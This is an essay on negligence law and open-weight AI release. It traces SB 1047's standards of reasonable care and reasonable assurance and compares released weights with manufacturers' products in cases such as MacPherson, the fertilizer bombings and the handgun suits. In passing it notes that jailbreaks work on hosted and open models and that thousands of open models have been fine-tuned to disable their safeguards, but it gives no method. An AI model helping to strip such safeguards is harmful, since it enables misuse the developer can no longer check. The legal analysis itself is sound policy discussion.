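# Whether a developer can take reasonable care when it cannot control released model weights

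## Open weights, lost control and what reasonable care means in law

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model remotely. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the developer can no longer recall the copies, monitor their use or switch them off. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over them, including copies held by others. The dispute over open release was about whether a developer can take reasonable care over a model it cannot recall.

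In everyday life, people can take reasonable care even when they cannot control what happens afterwards. A pharmacist cannot retrieve a medicine once a patient has swallowed it, but can still take care when dispensing it. The case of AI is harder, partly because strangers can alter a published model far more easily than a patient can alter a pill, and partly because people disagreed about what a promise of "care" commits a developer to.

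### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, an essay critical of the bill, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) printed the first few weights of Llama 3 70B, a model Meta had published. The weights are small decimals such as 0.0005 and -0.0016. A program of under 300 lines predicts the next word by multiplying them with other lists of numbers that represent the words of a prompt. Training starts from random weights. The program predicts the next word in some text, compares its prediction with the actual word, adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

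The end product is a file that is not especially large. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which would fit on a memory stick. It can run on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights instead of random ones. It is cheap because someone else has already paid to train the original model, which according to Howard usually takes more than 99% of the computation. His example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that repeated Beijing's official positions when a tester asked about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang. Other people fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03% of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, contradicted those positions. This is good evidence that a little training can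 change which answers a model gives, but it does not show whether a little training can also add a dangerous skill that the model lacked.

A copy of a released model is a derivative, whether it is unmodified, fine-tuned or combined with other software. (SB 1047 had a narrower legal term, "covered model derivative", with limits on computing power and cost.)

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers. Users reach it through a website or an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can monitor what people ask, use filters to block harmful requests and answers, and close accounts. If it finds a weakness, it can update the model, and all users get the new version with their next request. If things go badly wrong, it can shut the service down. None of these controls is perfect.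 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, work on both hosted and open models.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer cannot see their requests. Users can turn off any filter the developer supplied and choose not to install an improved version. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, which makes their spread hard to trace. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could train it to cause harm, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

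Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and took it down within hours. They explained in a 16 April statement, quoted by Android Authority, that they had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. By the time they removed it, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. Microsoft could have taken effective care only before the upload.

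Developers still publish weights, and they have serious reasons to. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published just after the company released two open-weight models, calls safe open-weight models public goods because they put development and safety research in many hands. The same abstract calls release irreversible. The stakes rise as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so today's leading hosted models are a fair guide to what people may soon be able to download. Some developers have begun to set limits. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a framework that restricts the release of weights under certain conditions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety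 conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the general argument for such limits: most controls on use disappear at release, so a developer needs a different margin of safety beforehand.

### The elements of negligence

"Reasonable care" is a term from negligence, the part of civil law under which people pay for harm their carelessness causes. A claimant must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the harm is damage the law compensates. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), reduces these to three findings, the last being that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

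The judge decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care. California starts from a broad Civil Code rule, reprinted in the online casebook chapter H2O's *Breach of Duty*, that everyone is responsible for injuries that result from a want of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Applying this rule to a developer who releases weights is complicated because the harm people fear from open weights mostly comes through someone else's misuse. The notes to the jury instruction quote decisions holding that a defendant owes no duty to protect others from third parties unless a special relationship exists. They also quote a decision that the absence of a general duty to safeguard others is no defence for a person who put the victim in peril. A developer would cite the decisions on third parties, while a victim would cite the decision on peril, arguing that publishing weights itself creates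 danger. Courts have considered comparable arguments since 1916, in cases against manufacturers over products they no longer controlled.

The jury usually decides whether a defendant breached its duty of care, and the test is objective. Under the instruction reprinted in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a person is negligent if they do something that "a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation" or fail to do something that such a person would do. A developer's sincere belief that it was careful therefore does not determine whether it was negligent.

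Whether care was reasonable depends partly on what people could know at the time. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, the main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. The law professor Benjamin Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, stresses that negligence depends on how matters looked to a reasonable person beforehand, even if hindsight may show how much precaution an activity deserved. A developer that releases weights is therefore not negligent for failing to prevent a method of misuse that nobody could have anticipated. But failing to look for risks is no defence, because a risk counts if a reasonable person would have foreseen it, even if the defendant did not. The Restatement's commentary adds that reasonable care sometimes requires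 steps to find out how likely an injury is. After the experience with fine-tuned copies, a developer could hardly claim that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable.

Under the Restatement, someone whose carelessness causes harm is liable only if the harm came from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its standard illustration, which Zipursky repeats, a father hands his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. The claim fails because giving her the gun was negligent due to the risk that she might fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Suppose a copy of WizardLM 2 had later helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The missed test was for toxicity, which concerns abusive or offensive output, and a court could well find that this omission had nothing to do with the break-in. The hospital would need to show that a careful developer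 would have taken some other precaution, such as testing the model's hacking ability.

### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing risk against burden comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a harbour accident. On 4 January 1944, the crew of a tug in New York adjusted the mooring lines of a row of six barges. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

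Every vessel sometimes breaks from her moorings, Hand reasoned, so the owner's duty depends on the probability that she will (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). To omit a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand expected the barge's owner to allow for other people's carelessness, because hurried crews in a crowded wartime harbour were likely to do some of the work badly. He did not require moorings that never fail. He also considered the burden that caution would place on the attendant, and said the barge "must not be" a prison for him.

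Read literally, the formula credits a precaution with removing the entire risk, which few precautions do. The economists Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, show that the proper comparison is with the change in probability:

B < ΔP × L

In their example, an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The potential victim can halve the chance for $40, and the potential injurer can eliminate it for $60. If neither does anything, both are negligent, because the victim could have spent $40 to avoid $50 of expected loss and the injurer could have spent $60 to avoid $100. But if the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer's $60 would avoid only the remaining $50, so an injurer who does nothing is not at fault.

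This correction matters a great deal for open weights. A safeguard that any competent user can remove in an afternoon barely changes P, so a releaser earns little credit for including it, however much it cost. But when the possible harm is grave, even a small reduction in P can justify a costly precaution. Where SB 1047 measured harms in money, its threshold was $500 million. For a harm of that size, a precaution that lowers the probability by one in a thousand is worth $500,000. Nobody can measure such probabilities with much confidence, and Hand offered the algebra only as a possible aid to thought. The formula is useful mainly for identifying what the parties must argue about.

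Withholding the weights is also a precaution, but it removes only the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what people could already do without it. That risk may be small if a comparable model is already available to download. The burden of withholding is what the world loses by not having the model. The law is unsettled on how to weigh this burden, because much of the loss falls on outside researchers and businesses, and American courts have rarely counted the harm that a precaution does to third parties.

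### SB 1047 and three standards of responsibility

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophe from the most powerful models. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations for more than $10 million. They had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, test for "critical harms" such as mass casualties, and keep the ability to shut down the models they controlled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, explains that the shutdown duty did not cover released copies held by other people. The duty of care still extended to derivatives. The Assembly passed the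 bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it a day later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not object to the standard of care or mention open weights.

While SB 1047 was before the legislature, an amendment in August 2024 replaced its standard of reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Reasonable assurance means justified confidence in a result, short of certainty, and falls between a guarantee and reasonable care in strictness. A guarantee promises a result, and the promisor breaks it whenever the harm occurs. Strict liability has much the same effect, since a defendant pays for harm without any finding of fault, even if it took care. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a court examines what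 the defendant did in light of what it could have known. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), summarising the July text, described a protocol that had to provide "reasonable assurance" about the models a developer would produce, including derivatives.

Suppose a developer runs every test known to specialists, including an attempt to fine-tune its own model for harm, finds nothing alarming, and releases the weights. Three years later, someone uses a derivative in a deadly attack, by a method nobody had foreseen. A developer that had given a guarantee has broken it, while one that owed reasonable care has very probably met its duty. Under reasonable assurance, the result depends on how good the evidence was at release. If the available tests were too crude to justify confidence in what strangers might make of the model, the developer fell short when it released the weights, however diligent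 it had been and whether or not an attack followed.

When the possible harm is very large, though, reasonable care comes closer to requiring assurance. A developer may test as well as anyone can and still have serious doubts about whether release could lead to a catastrophe, and a reasonable person might then decline to publish. SB 1047 in its final form prohibited release where an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains the phrase as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is close to circular and leaves the decision to whoever applies it.

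## 1916 to 2023: makers whose products had left their hands

Manufacturers rarely control their products at the moment of an injury. Nineteenth-century law excused most of them from liability because of the privity rule, not because they lacked control. Under that rule, a maker owed care only to the buyer with whom it had a contract, with a few exceptions. The rule's best-known source is *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English decision of 1842 that denied compensation to a man hurt when a mail coach broke down. New York's highest court abandoned the rule in 1916. American courts have since had to decide how much care a maker owes to people it will never meet, including the victims of criminals.

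### The Buick wheel

The Buick Motor Company sold a car to a dealer in Schenectady, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. While he was in the car, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and he was thrown out and injured. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier, which had already sold it 80,000 others with no known case of defective wood. Buick had not inspected the wheel, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the fault. The company argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer.

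Cardozo (1916), writing for the majority in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, noted that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. He reviewed earlier decisions about a mislabelled poison, a painters' scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. In each, the maker's duty came from a danger it could foresee, whether or not it had a contract with the victim. Cardozo concluded that a maker must make a product carefully if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when made carelessly, and if the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The danger must be probable, not just possible, because almost anything could hurt someone if it were defective.

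Under the second condition, losing control of a product is a reason to take more care beforehand. Nobody after Buick was going to test the wheel, so Buick had the last good chance to find the fault. Cardozo contrasted an older case in which a steam boiler exploded after its buyer had tested it. That manufacturer knew its own test was not the final one, and it escaped liability. Buick only had to carry out "ordinary and simple tests" before the car went on sale. It did not have to guarantee the wheels or monitor the car afterwards.

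Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, objecting that the ruling extended sellers' liability further than the court had ever approved. Cardozo's view prevailed across the country. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article about the case, quotes a standard textbook's statement that Cardozo "substantially abolished the privity rule for negligence cases".

But Buick's wheel was defective when it left the factory, and nobody meant any harm. A maker's duty is harder to define when its product works as designed and a stranger uses it to commit a crime.

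### The Restatement rules on third parties

A person whose carelessness helped a criminal can still be liable for the harm. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, covers conduct that is negligent partly because a third person is likely to act in a particular way. If the third person then acts that way, the act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. For example, a landlord who negligently leaves locks broken cannot escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar, because locks are meant to prevent burglary.

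Under Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in its 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm, conduct can lack reasonable care insofar as it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. When an independent act also helped to cause the harm, Section 34 limits liability to harm that resulted from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who carelessly failed to secure a building against intruders would therefore be liable for a burglary, but probably not for an assault by a guest whom a tenant had let in.

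None of these sections requires the defendant to control the wrongdoer. A court applying them can still reject a claim by holding that the defendant owed the victim no duty, or that the crime was too remote a possibility for a reasonable person to guard against. State courts may also depart from the Restatements, and many use older terms, saying that a "supervening" or "superseding" cause breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury.

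### Fertilizer and two bombings

In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate destroyed the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had made the ammonium nitrate and that Timothy McVeigh or Terry Nichols had bought it under an alias from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. They claimed that ICI had sold an explosive grade mislabelled as fertilizer, and that real fertilizer-grade material could not have caused such damage. They also alleged that the industry knew of additives that would have prevented the explosion, and that ICI had been warned at a trade symposium in the early 1970s, attended by people from the company, where a speaker described how someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town.

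Chief Judge David Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.*, assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and still dismissed the case. Under Oklahoma law, a later act breaks the causal chain if it is independent of the defendant's conduct, adequate by itself to bring about the result, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell held that the Oklahoma City bombing was independent because selling fertilizer neither invites people to bomb a building nor leads to it in the ordinary course of events. It was adequate by itself because the product had at most made the crime possible or easier. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen that terrorists might someday use ammonium nitrate somewhere in the United States, but held that this was not enough to make the bombing reasonably foreseeable, noting that the typical customer was a farmer.

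Russell's weakest claim is that the bombers' act was adequate by itself to cause the harm. On the facts he had to assume, the bombers could not have caused the same destruction with ordinary fertilizer, so ICI's choice of product mattered. His point about foreseeability is stronger, but it depends on how precisely a defendant must foresee a crime. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, nevertheless affirmed the dismissal in 1998.

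A year later another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached the same result in *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), a case over the bomb that killed six people at the World Trade Center in February 1993. The defendants made ammonium nitrate and urea, both sold as small white fertilizer pellets. The Port Authority, which owned the building, named a specific precaution, a method Samuel Porter had patented in 1968 to stop ammonium nitrate fertilizer from detonating by adding 5 to 10% of another fertilizer, at what the complaint called a nominal cost. Anyone had been free to use the patent since 1985. Several European countries had restricted explosive fertilizers during the 1970s, and Peru had banned sales of both products in 1992 because guerrillas were making bombs from them.

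The Third Circuit found no duty under New York or New Jersey law. Neither product could explode until the terrorists mixed it with other substances, and the maker of a harmless raw material need not stop buyers from turning it into something dangerous. Manufacturers also did not have to prevent a crime wholly unrelated to the product's purpose. The court added that once the makers had sold the fertilizer, they could not control what happened to it or how the terrorists built the bomb. It also held that the terrorists' acts had broken the chain of causation, and it left any expansion of liability to the legislature.

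Lack of control was therefore one of several reasons that helped the fertilizer makers. But it did not stop them from taking care, because they could have mixed in the additive before selling the fertilizer. If the Port Authority was right about the additive's cost, weighing burden against risk, as in the Hand formula, might well have gone against them. The court never made that comparison, because without a duty there was no breach to assess.

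New Jersey and New York law differed on whether a manufacturer is responsible after someone alters its product. In New Jersey, it can remain responsible if the industry's general experience made the alteration reasonably foreseeable. New York law protected manufacturers much more. The Third Circuit relied on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, in which New York's highest court cleared the maker of a machine that injured a worker after someone had removed its safety guards. The New York court held that manufacturers were not responsible for later substantial changes, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The Third Circuit also cited *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, about a woman who died after a stranger put cyanide into Tylenol capsules. Someone had tampered with Tylenol in the same way four years earlier, and solid caplets would have made this harder, but a federal court applying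 New York law found no duty to design against criminal tampering.

Under New Jersey's rule, the fertilizer makers won only because the court considered the bombing a "remote or theoretical possibility" in 1993. That finding is debatable, because several governments had already legislated against the danger. It also applies only to 1993, and a court could decide differently after further attacks.

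### Guns and the limits of duty

Gun makers could foresee shootings. In *Hamilton*, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in 1995, arguing that careless distribution fed an illegal market. They proposed precautions such as selling only through dealers with a regular shop, training sales staff to recognise people buying on someone else's behalf, and limiting bulk purchases. After a four-week trial of 25 of the companies, the jury found that 15 had failed to use reasonable care. It awarded damages only to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled, and to his mother. Nobody found the gun, so the court divided Fox's $3.95 million among three manufacturers according to their shares of the national market, with Beretta's part set at 6.03%.

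The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the makers had owed a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals held that they had not. The court explained that foreseeability determines how far an existing duty extends but does not create one. A defendant generally has no duty to control other people's conduct, "even where as a practical matter defendant can exercise such control". Exceptions arise from relationships, such as those between employer and employee or landlord and tenant. Even a landlord's duty has limits. In an earlier case about a housing project with broken door locks, the court had found that the landlord owed no duty to a passer-by whom an attacker dragged in from the street.

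In New York, the power to influence what happens later is not enough to create a duty, and lacking that power did not excuse Buick. The New York Court of Appeals was worried about how many people could sue, which might include every victim of gun violence, and about how many hands a gun passes through. It also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that better marketing would have prevented their injuries, or that particular kinds of dealer supplied a disproportionate share of crime guns. Their reforms would also have cut off many lawful sales to responsible buyers. The court therefore considered how caution would affect people outside the lawsuit, but in deciding whether the makers had a duty, not whether they had breached one.

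California starts from the opposite presumption. Its Civil Code requires ordinary care, with exceptions only by statute or for a clear public policy. Courts consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how a duty would burden the defendant and affect the community. *Merrill v. Navegar* might have tested that approach on a manufacturer whose product a killer had obtained through ordinary shops.

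On 1 July 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six at 101 California Street, an office building in San Francisco. Two of his three weapons were semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar, which had advertised the model's finish as offering "excellent resistance to finger prints". Ferri had bought them in Nevada through licensed dealers. As far as the record showed, the sales were legal except that he lied about where he lived. The survivors and victims' families argued that Navegar should never have released such a weapon to the general public, because it suited mass killing and had no legitimate civilian use. They did not argue that the guns malfunctioned or that an advertisement had inspired the attack.

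A divided intermediate court allowed the negligence claim, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (Chin, 2001). The reversal rested on a 1983 statute, not on Navegar's loss of control over the guns. The statute prohibited product liability claims based on the argument that a firearm's risks outweighed its benefits. The plaintiffs said they were challenging Navegar's careless conduct, not the gun's design. Chin replied that selling to the public is part of every product liability case, so the claim that Navegar should not have sold this gun to the public was the prohibited argument in other words.

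*Merrill* is therefore weak authority for the idea that a maker owes no care over products it has sold. The statute protected only firearms and ammunition, and California repealed it in 2002. Chin also restated the ordinary rule for negligent design, which balances the same factors as the Hand formula. But the legislature had stated in the statute that it was declaring existing law, and the trial judge had found that courts in state after state refused to hold gun manufacturers liable merely because criminals might misuse their products.

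### Suppliers who knew their customers

A supplier is in a much weaker position when it knows what a particular customer plans to do with its product. In *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Co.* (3d Cir. 1975), a manufacturer sold chemicals to a retailer knowing that the retailer intended to use them in illegal firecracker kits. The New York Court of Appeals cited the case in *Hamilton* as an example of when a manufacturer may be liable for complicity in dangerous or illegal activity. Like the fertilizer makers, Hummel sold ingredients that someone else would turn into explosives, and it no longer had them when the kits went out. But it knew the retailer's plan and could have refused the sale.

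The wider rule is negligent entrustment. As the New York Court of Appeals applied section 390 of the Restatement (Second), someone who supplies a dangerous object must not give it to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The duty can extend to later recipients whom the supplier could reasonably anticipate. The court said this rule might well oblige a gun maker to stop supplying distributors it knew were regularly selling into the trafficking market. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* had no evidence of such knowledge. They suggested that manufacturers could identify corrupt dealers from police requests to trace guns, but the authorities did not tell manufacturers why they wanted a trace or what it had revealed.

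According to the New York Appellate Digest (2013), an appeals court in a later New York case, *Williams v. Beemiller*, allowed a shooting victim to pursue claims against a gun's manufacturer, distributor and resellers. The court distinguished *Hamilton* because the plaintiffs there had been unable to connect specific manufacturers with the criminals. The court ruled on the allegations before any trial, so the decision shows only that such a claim can proceed.

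Some suppliers have a duty of care even though they know nothing about the person who gets hurt. The New York Court of Appeals listed decisions involving defective dynamite, badly packaged hazardous substances and propane with too little odorant. Propane has almost no smell, so suppliers add an odorant to make leaks noticeable. It protects people in houses the supplier will never visit, long after the gas has left the supplier's tanks. The court distinguished these cases from *Hamilton* because they involved a missing safety feature or an inadequate warning, whereas the problem with the handguns was that "they work too well".

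### Starting something one cannot do safely

Under section 299 of the Restatement (Second), an act may be negligent if a person does it without the competence that a reasonable person in their position would recognise as necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk to others. A defendant may therefore be negligent even if it did its best once the activity was under way. For example, a man who has never sailed may be negligent for taking passengers out in a gale, even if he then steers as well as he can.

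The rule matters for products because a maker's last effective decision is often whether to sell at all. A company that cannot carry out the checks that a kind of product needs is not excused from them, and may have to hire someone who can, or wait. Cardozo applied a similar idea to Buick. He distinguished the company from an employer who buys a tool for a worker and relies on the toolmaker's skill. Buick made cars, so it had to be able to test a wheel and could not rely on the supplier's good reputation instead.

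Section 299 applies only if the risk is unreasonable and a reasonable person could recognise that they lack the skill to manage it. A novice sailor can recognise this in a gale. What the rule requires is less clear when nobody has the relevant skill, as with a new technology whose misuse even specialists cannot predict. The sensible reading treats ignorance as part of the risk, so going ahead may be reasonable if the worst plausible outcome is mild but unreasonable if it is a disaster. The section also does not create a duty where a court has found none, so it would not have saved the claims against the fertilizer makers.

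### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

The time for almost every precaution in these cases was before the product changed hands. Buick could have tapped the wheel, the fertilizer makers could have changed the recipe, and Hummel could have turned down an order. After selling an item, a maker could no longer take such precautions with it, but gained arguments about duty and causation, which often succeeded when a criminal had intervened. None of the decisions held that a maker is incapable of taking care because it will later lose control.

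Those earlier precautions matter more for published files than for goods. A manufacturer releases its goods in batches and still controls the next one. If a bombing reveals a danger, the manufacturer can change the recipe, and the old stock will eventually run out. A developer that publishes a model's weights supplies everyone who will ever want them in a single act, and the first version remains usable after a safer one appears.

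Scarcity also gives sellers of physical goods some protection that developers who release model weights lack. The Oklahoma City bombers had to buy a large quantity of fertilizer from a shop, and the explosion used it up, whereas anyone with a file can copy it with almost no effort or expense and still have the original. Altered goods also usually stay where they are. Removing the guards from a machine endangers the people who work near it, but someone who removes the safeguards from a model can upload the altered version for everyone else to use.

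Negligent entrustment is also harder to apply to released weights, because it depends on what a supplier knew about the recipient, and a developer who posts weights for public download has no particular recipient to assess. That might protect the developer from this kind of claim, but the developer has also given up the precaution available to Hummel, which was to refuse a suspicious buyer.

A developer can test every unmodified copy of a model by testing one, because the copies are identical. Buick would have had to inspect every wheel, since one could be rotten and the next sound. The developer loses this advantage once people modify the copies. A court would then have to decide whether the model is more like the fertilizer pellet, which was harmless until terrorists added something, or the handgun, which was dangerous as sold. Neither comparison helps someone suing the developer, because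 the fertilizer makers and the gun makers both won. The scale of copying could also hurt a victim's case, since the New York court refused to impose a duty on gun makers partly because so many people might sue.

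## February to July 2024: SB 1047 asks for reasonable assurance

In the fertilizer case, the Third Circuit left legislatures to decide whether makers should be liable for what criminals do with their products. SB 1047 was an attempt to settle that question for AI. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between 7 February and 3 September 2024, and the standard for developers changed several times. The phrase "reasonable assurance" was in the first version, but it did not become the bill's main test of a model's safety until June.

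### The exemption in the early drafts

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February. The bill required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause mass casualties, or similarly grave harm, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. A developer that could exclude this possibility made a "positive safety determination" and was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Any other developer had to secure the weights, write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and test it again after training.

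The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modification, which included fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools and removing its safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer that released its model's weights therefore had to consider what the model could do after someone had trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

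The determination was easier to make for models behind the frontier. A developer could make it if its model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than one that already had a determination. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that in principle only organisations training the most powerful models would have to make their case without such a comparison.

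By 16 April the bill's title had changed slightly, to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), and the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer could not claim the exemption if it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a recognised standards or testing body had already identified it. This tied the developer's responsibility to existing knowledge, much as negligence law does. The bill also excused honest mistakes if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. A developer that had already published the weights could report its error but could not stop others from running their copies.

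### The June amendments

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener then amended it in the Assembly on 5 June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new wording in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). To qualify for the exemption, a developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. The amendment's only definition of the phrase was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

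The exemption lasted about two more weeks. On 18 June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing it, partly because of a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce. The chamber had pointed out that developers had to decide on the exemption before training began, when they had no trained model to test. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above a certain size were risky.

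The committee's text required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol that, if followed, would provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not "produce" a covered model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The protocol also had to identify tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that derivatives did not pose such a risk. This applied even if a stranger who fine-tuned the model, rather than its developer, produced the derivative. A separate clause prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. Earlier drafts had told developers to "refrain" from such releases, and the committee worried that this might require only that they try.

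The committee also made the releaser's task harder by deleting the general comparison with what people could do without a covered model. It did so because the comparison would have excused, for example, an autonomous robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have stabbed them with a knife. The replacement excluded only harms from information the public could already find elsewhere. A releaser could therefore no longer answer every concern by showing that its model added little marginal risk, although this would presumably still have helped it argue that the risk was not unreasonable.

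### What auditors mean by the phrase

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which opposed the bill, complained to Wiener in August that the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant, except that it did not mean certainty. That was true, but auditors have long used the phrase. International Standard on Auditing 200, which sets out the aims of an audit of a company's accounts, defines it as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Auditors reach it by gathering enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. They cannot reach certainty, because most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For instance, an auditor may check a few hundred invoices out of a million and miss a clever fraud.

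The bill did not refer to this standard, and a court might have read the phrase differently. Mowshowitz, for example, assumed it meant what it means elsewhere in law. Under the auditing meaning, a developer would have needed high confidence that the risk of a critical harm was not unreasonable, which is different from high confidence that no critical harm would occur. If a reasonable person would tolerate a one in 100,000 chance of a particular disaster, for example, the developer would have needed strong evidence that the true chance was no higher.

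Some critics nevertheless said that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* contrasts this claim with the bill's own definition of reasonable assurance. The committee's text also required a developer to certify its compliance each year and include an assessment of the risk that its protocol might fail to prevent critical harms, which suggests that the legislature did not expect a guarantee.

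Reasonable assurance was still demanding for a developer releasing weights. An auditor's invoices already exist, so a properly chosen sample supports an inference about the rest. When a developer publishes weights, most of the derivatives do not exist yet. The developer can fine-tune its own model in a hundred ways and study the results, but it cannot randomly sample what strangers will do over the following years with methods that nobody has invented.

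### Who answered for a modified model

The early drafts defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, or a combination of the model with other software, unless it was trained entirely independently. They set no limit on how much a later developer could add. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* said that if someone else built on Llama 3 400B, a large model that Meta was then training, Meta would remain responsible for safety. Read literally, the drafts kept Meta responsible even if the later developer spent ten times as much on computing as Meta had.

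Under the amendment of 5 June, a fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used for the original training. Mowshowitz, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, explained that below this threshold the original developer had done "most of the work" and should bear the consequences. Developers whose models others could fine-tune also had to give those people enough information to calculate the threshold.

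The Assembly committee replaced the fine-tuning threshold of 25% of the original training computation with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, which a new state agency could revise from 2027. This made little difference for a model that only just qualified as covered, with 10^26 operations of training, since 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with ten times as much computation, it lowered the threshold from 25% to 3%. Anyone who fine-tuned above the threshold became the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the committee's definition of a developer did not include people below the threshold, so they had no duties under these provisions and the original developer remained responsible.

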